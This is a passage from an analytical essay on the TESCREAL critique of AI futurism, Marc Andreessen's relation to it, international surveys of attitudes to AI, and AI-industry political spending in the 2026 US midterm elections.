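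This is good evidence that the two camps have similar origins and similar hopes. They nearly agree about the next million years, but they disagree about what governments should do about AI now. Yudkowsky wants research to stop, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people. Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky on this question because Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, as Ozy Brennan points out in Asterisk. Most of Torres's best evidence also comes from Verdon, and Andreessen may not agree with Verdon about replacing biology.

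### Objections to the bundle

Brennan, who belongs to the Rationalist community, accepts that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share assumptions that would surprise an outsider. Both think human minds aren't special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on voting and free speech but on little else. A medieval peasant would find "liberal democracy" a useful name for what the two parties share, but would be wrong to infer that Republicans hold Democratic views. Brennan thinks Torres makes the same kind of mistake by treating people who accept one TESCREAL idea as if they accepted the rest.

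The analogy supports Torres as well as Brennan, because it shows that a name for shared assumptions can be useful as long as nobody uses it to predict a person's other beliefs. Brennan has since drawn a sharper distinction between the camps, telling Religion News Service in 2026 that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was. Many AI safety advocates, by contrast, expect it to be able to kill everyone or make people immortal. The difference is important, but Brennan overstates it, since Andreessen's "intelligence takeoff" would be a much bigger change than the internet. In the same interview, Brennan says that Rationalists and effective altruists often dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar to his.

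Eli Sennesh and James Hughes objected more harshly in a 2023 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes directs. They called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They argued against the acronym again in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*, where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't know how close they are to these ideas. But Hughes is a good counterexample to the idea that TESCREAL has a single politics, since he is a left-wing transhumanist who has little in common with Andreessen on markets.

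The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. He also accused Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder" and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and "often racist". This reply defends the account's tone but does not answer the historical objection. Computer scientists hoped to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s, about three decades before the organised futurist movements in the acronym, so those movements alone cannot explain the origins of the ambition to build AGI.

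### How many of the seven beliefs are enough?

In their First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres don't require a TESCREAList to hold all seven ideologies, and they appear to apply the word to people who endorse any or all of them. Torres used a stricter definition in a 2023 article, where a TESCREAList had to either hold most of the ideologies or have links to more than one. Globaia, which publishes an online guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of the views. In her summary, Jaiswal describes the wealthy people Gebru and Torres name, including Andreessen, as subscribing to the ideologies "and/or their techno-utopian vision of the future".

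The choice of rule makes a large difference. The table applies four rules to Andreessen, Verdon and an imaginary effective altruist who gives money for malaria nets and has no interest in AI or space.

| Beliefs required | Andreessen | Verdon | Malaria donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | No | No | No |
| At least four | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| At least two | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

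It is unclear whether Andreessen counts as a TESCREAList under the second rule, because he clearly shares only the Extropian outlook and holds several of the others in part. The "at least two" rule gives the most sensible results here. The loosest rule counts someone who only wants to prevent malaria as a TESCREAList, so we could infer almost nothing from the label about what a person thinks of AI.

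### What one person's use of the label can prove

Andreessen's reported use of "TESCREAList" suggests that he recognised some of his own views in the list, or at least didn't mind the association, but it doesn't show that the seven ideologies form one movement. One person can hold several views without the groups that hold them sharing leaders, money or aims. Showing that they form a movement would take evidence about many people, such as a survey finding that those who hold one of the views usually hold the others, or records of shared funding and institutions. Gebru and Torres do offer evidence of overlapping communities, which doesn't depend on Andreessen's use of the word.

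His profile is even less relevant to the claim that the ideologies descend from eugenics. That claim is about what people wrote and did in the twentieth century, so an investor can't confirm it by adopting a label in 2023. He also didn't endorse the critics' history by using their acronym.

Claims of intellectual descent are also easy to make. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own rhetoric about futurist religion to theological and ideological debates of the early to mid twentieth century. Even if that history is accurate, it doesn't make Gebru and Torres wrong about AI. Likewise, Julian Huxley's role in the eugenics movement doesn't show what a transhumanist believes today.

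Andreessen's writing is better evidence of his views on eugenics than his profile, and it is mixed. He shares the preoccupation with intelligence that worries Gebru and Torres, and writes that smart people and societies do better on "virtually every metric we can measure". But he wants to expand intelligence as broadly as possible and increase the population by billions. Unlike the first eugenicists, he proposes no test of who should have children.

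## How did the embrace affect the dispute over whose values AI futurism serves?

Critics cited Andreessen's profile to show that a powerful man held the views they described, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Safety advocates and defenders of the technology industry had many arguments about the label that did not depend on it. His manifesto and political spending have mattered more, because they show what he wants governments to do.

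### How critics used the example

Torres reported the profile in an article that explained the acronym to general readers. In the profile, a billionaire apparently said he believed in the bundle of seven ideologies, something those readers might well have doubted anyone did.

Zuckerman argues in his Prospect column that the worldviews embedded in ChatGPT and similar systems could have a lasting effect on the world. He therefore dislikes the quarrel between accelerationists and doomers, in which the worldviews of a few powerful people overshadow questions he considers more important. He writes that if justice and representation governed the conversation, "we would be paying more attention to whom AI systems include and ...", a passage that DAIR quotes on its web page about the TESCREAL bundle.

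The profile supports only the first part of this argument, that some powerful people hold these views. Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, which builds AI models, so his outlook plausibly has some influence on them. But board members are far removed from the choices that shape a chatbot's answers, and a profile of one man can't show what a public debate has crowded out.

The critics don't depend on the example either, and without the profile they would have lost little more than a good anecdote. DAIR's page doesn't mention the example but recommends Torres's article comparing e/acc with effective altruism, which draws on the two groups' own writing. From October 2023, critics could also quote the manifesto, which Andreessen had signed and published.

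### How safety advocates and defenders replied

Safety advocates had reason to resent being grouped with Andreessen, who had put "existential risk" on his list of enemies. Brennan's complaint that the label lumps together people who want opposite things looks stronger now than it did in 2023, because the two camps have since spent tens of millions of dollars against each other in elections. Torres can still call this a family dispute, but voters learn very little from the label about what someone would do about AI, because it covers both sides.

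Pethokoukis, defending the industry, mostly argued that the manifesto's critics had their economics wrong. The political writer Richard Hanania conceded much more. In *Understanding the Tech Right*, he finds Gebru and Torres easy to mock but "generally correct" that something interesting is happening in tech, and says the ideology they describe is "not too far off from my worldview". He doesn't mention Andreessen's profile, though he names Andreessen among the industry's openly right-wing pundits. As further evidence, he reports that tech was by far the most common field among his readers, but this is better evidence about his newsletter's audience than about the industry.

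Hanania's description of his own side supports the critics' case more than the profile does. He writes that these technologists accept inequality and think biology plays a large part in what becomes of individuals and groups. Gebru and Torres trace such attitudes to eugenics, while Hanania praises the technologists for holding them. He knew some of the people he was describing, so his testimony deserves some weight. But it is one admirer's account of a circle of right-wing entrepreneurs, and it is little evidence about someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity because an effective altruist persuaded her to.

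Hanania also found the acronym horrible to hear and painful to look at, and proposed "the Tech Right" instead. The term has caught on. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI from the Higher Ground Institute, uses it for one of six factions and lists AI Safety and AI Ethics separately. Gage may not have taken the name from Hanania, but her categories put Andreessen and Yudkowsky in different camps, as Brennan wanted.

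By 2026 Hanania had changed his mind about the tech entrepreneurs, though not about their critics. *Why the Tech Right Failed* describes his earlier hope that self-made entrepreneurs would make American conservatism more factual and less populist. Instead, he writes, they took up conspiracy theories. He singles out Andreessen, with whom he had recorded podcasts, for getting his information from old books, podcasts, AI models and X. Hanania now shares the critics' doubt that rich technologists should lead everyone else, but they worry about inequality, while he worries that clever people who cut themselves off from journalists and experts start to believe nonsense.

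### Is optimism about AI a Western elite taste?

Surveys show more optimism about AI outside the West than in it, which suggests that such optimism is not mainly a taste of the Western elite.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries on whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The median shares were 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited, according to IT-Online. The mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. The level of worry varied widely between countries, as figures from IT-Online and from eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact* show.

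| Country | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil, Greece | About half in each |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% |
| India | 19% |
| South Korea | 16% |

Worry did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Brazil, a middle-income country, was among the most worried, while South Korea, a rich one, had an even smaller share of worried people than India.

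Two larger surveys followed in September 2026, each covering 37 countries. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026), but it also reported high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, 2026). Pew's results were more negative. It found pessimism about AI's effects on both employment and economic inequality, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). Americans were the third most pessimistic about jobs, with 71% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

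Gallup and Pew asked about different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect her brother to lose his job to it. Pew's 2025 question also offered a middle answer, which many people chose.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of Americans' views on AI for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI is therefore closer to the average adult's view in much of the world than to the average American's.

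That refutes the "Western" part of the charge but not the "elite" part. National averages can't show whether the enthusiasts in each country are richer or better educated than other people there. To test this, researchers would have to compare income groups within countries and ask what people hope AI will do for them.

People can feel positive about AI without supporting accelerationism. Accelerationists believe that governments should stop impeding the technology, and neither Gallup's question about feelings nor Pew's about excitement measures that belief. A student in Delhi might like her AI tutor and also want a law to stop its maker from selling her data. Pew asked in 2025 whom people trusted to regulate AI, and their own country and the EU ranked highest. That trust does not clearly imply support for Andreessen's campaign against regulation. In terms of the three parts of his universalism,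 the surveys suggest that many people expect to benefit from AI, but not that they want to leave the decisions to the market.

### Andreessen's politics since 2024

Andreessen called techno-optimism "not a political philosophy" in October 2023. For most of his career he had supported Democratic presidential candidates, including Bill Clinton, Al Gore and Hillary Clinton, although he gave $100,000 to help Mitt Romney in 2012. In July 2024 he announced that he would donate to super PACs backing Donald Trump. (These committees can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates.) He became an adviser to Trump that year and gave $3 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in the first half of 2025. In 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

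Andreessen has explained the switch as a reaction to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that Biden's staff told him and Horowitz at a May 2024 meeting that two or three large companies would run AI under close government control, with no competition from startups. Sam Altman has disputed this. If Andreessen's account is right, he had a reason to switch that fits his universalism, since such a policy would have shut out the programmer with the cheap laptop. He also had a financial reason, since the policy would have hurt his firm, which makes its money by investing in startups, and he may have acted on both.

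Andreessen's position on immigration has moved the other way. The manifesto praises a "virtual United Nations of talent", and he had long supported high-skilled immigration because it brings talent to American companies, but by January 2025 he said he was reconsidering. A virtual United Nations doesn't strictly require visas, since people can write software from anywhere. But most of the best-funded AI companies are American, and an engineer who can't move to the United States has a worse chance of working for one.

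Accelerationists may not have got what they wanted from Trump. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* calls him a "decel", the movement's own insult for people who slow technology down, and says that effective accelerationists "methodically blew off each of their toes". The insult fits Trump's public statements on AI badly. When the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September 2026, Trump sounded more accelerationist than they did, responding that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). 404 Media's charge makes more sense for technology in general, because a president can support data centres and still hold back research by cutting its funding or taxing imported equipment.

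### The 2026 midterm elections

Andreessen's largest political project on AI is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. He and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It campaigns for light regulation and for one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Gage summarises its donors as believing that AI means abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Most of these beliefs are already in the manifesto. Because the network spends money to turn the manifesto's claims into law, Andreessen's own conduct now supports Meyer's objection that the manifesto was political all along. Donations to candidates alone would not support it, since a philosopher can make them without his philosophy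 being political.

The network's most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the network gained nothing on policy because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) points out that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

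After that, AI donors became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed spending records for The Intercept shortly before the November election and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. It also spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, which is hard to reconcile with accelerationism. Hashim and Irwin report that the network received no new donations in the third quarter. An aide said that Ron Conway, one of its founding donors, regretted giving, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after employees protested.

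The network's one large expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andreessen is also a major donor to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost.

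Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, warns against reading these results as a popular verdict on accelerationism. Democrats won by historic margins across the country, and AI does not seem to have decided most people's votes. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost.

Polls differ widely on how important AI is to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of respondents chose AI or data centres as the most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll that let them name any issue. Gage finds that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two results are compatible because people can care about an issue without ranking it first, and it is easier for them to say an issue matters when the pollster names it. Neither poll shows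 that Graham lost her seat because of AI.

Local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of 41. But residents who object to a data centre's noise or its effect on their electricity bills may not object to AI.

Hashim expects the election to make strong federal AI legislation much more likely, partly because members of Congress now have less reason to fear Leading the Future. Hashim is not neutral about the network, having accused it of throwing "obscene amounts of money at politicians", and any such law would still need Trump's signature. But the campaign is relevant to the question of who decides, because Andreessen had far more money to spend on this election than almost any voter and still didn't get the result he wanted.

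### Did the quarrel crowd out present harms?

Zuckerman's complaint that accelerationists and doomers take attention away from present harms fits the donors of 2026 better than the voters. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the midterms, of which the Tech Right supplied $27.9 million and safety and populist groups supplied $44.4 million. Gage identifies three factions that spent heavily, and AI Ethics, the faction closest to Gebru's work, is not among them. A candidate could have found a rich ally on AI among the accelerationists or the people who fear catastrophe, but would have struggled to find one mainly concerned with biased algorithms or badly paid data workers.

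Voters, meanwhile, cared about current harms. They rejected data centres and worried about jobs, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. These differ somewhat from the harms Zuckerman had in mind when he asked whom AI systems exclude.

The same public takes the doomers' fear seriously. In a September 2026 poll that Hashim, Irwin and Ford cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". This makes existential risk hard to dismiss as a concern of the powerful alone, whatever its intellectual history. Many people seem to have both kinds of worry. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen expressed both when he told The Intercept that companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".
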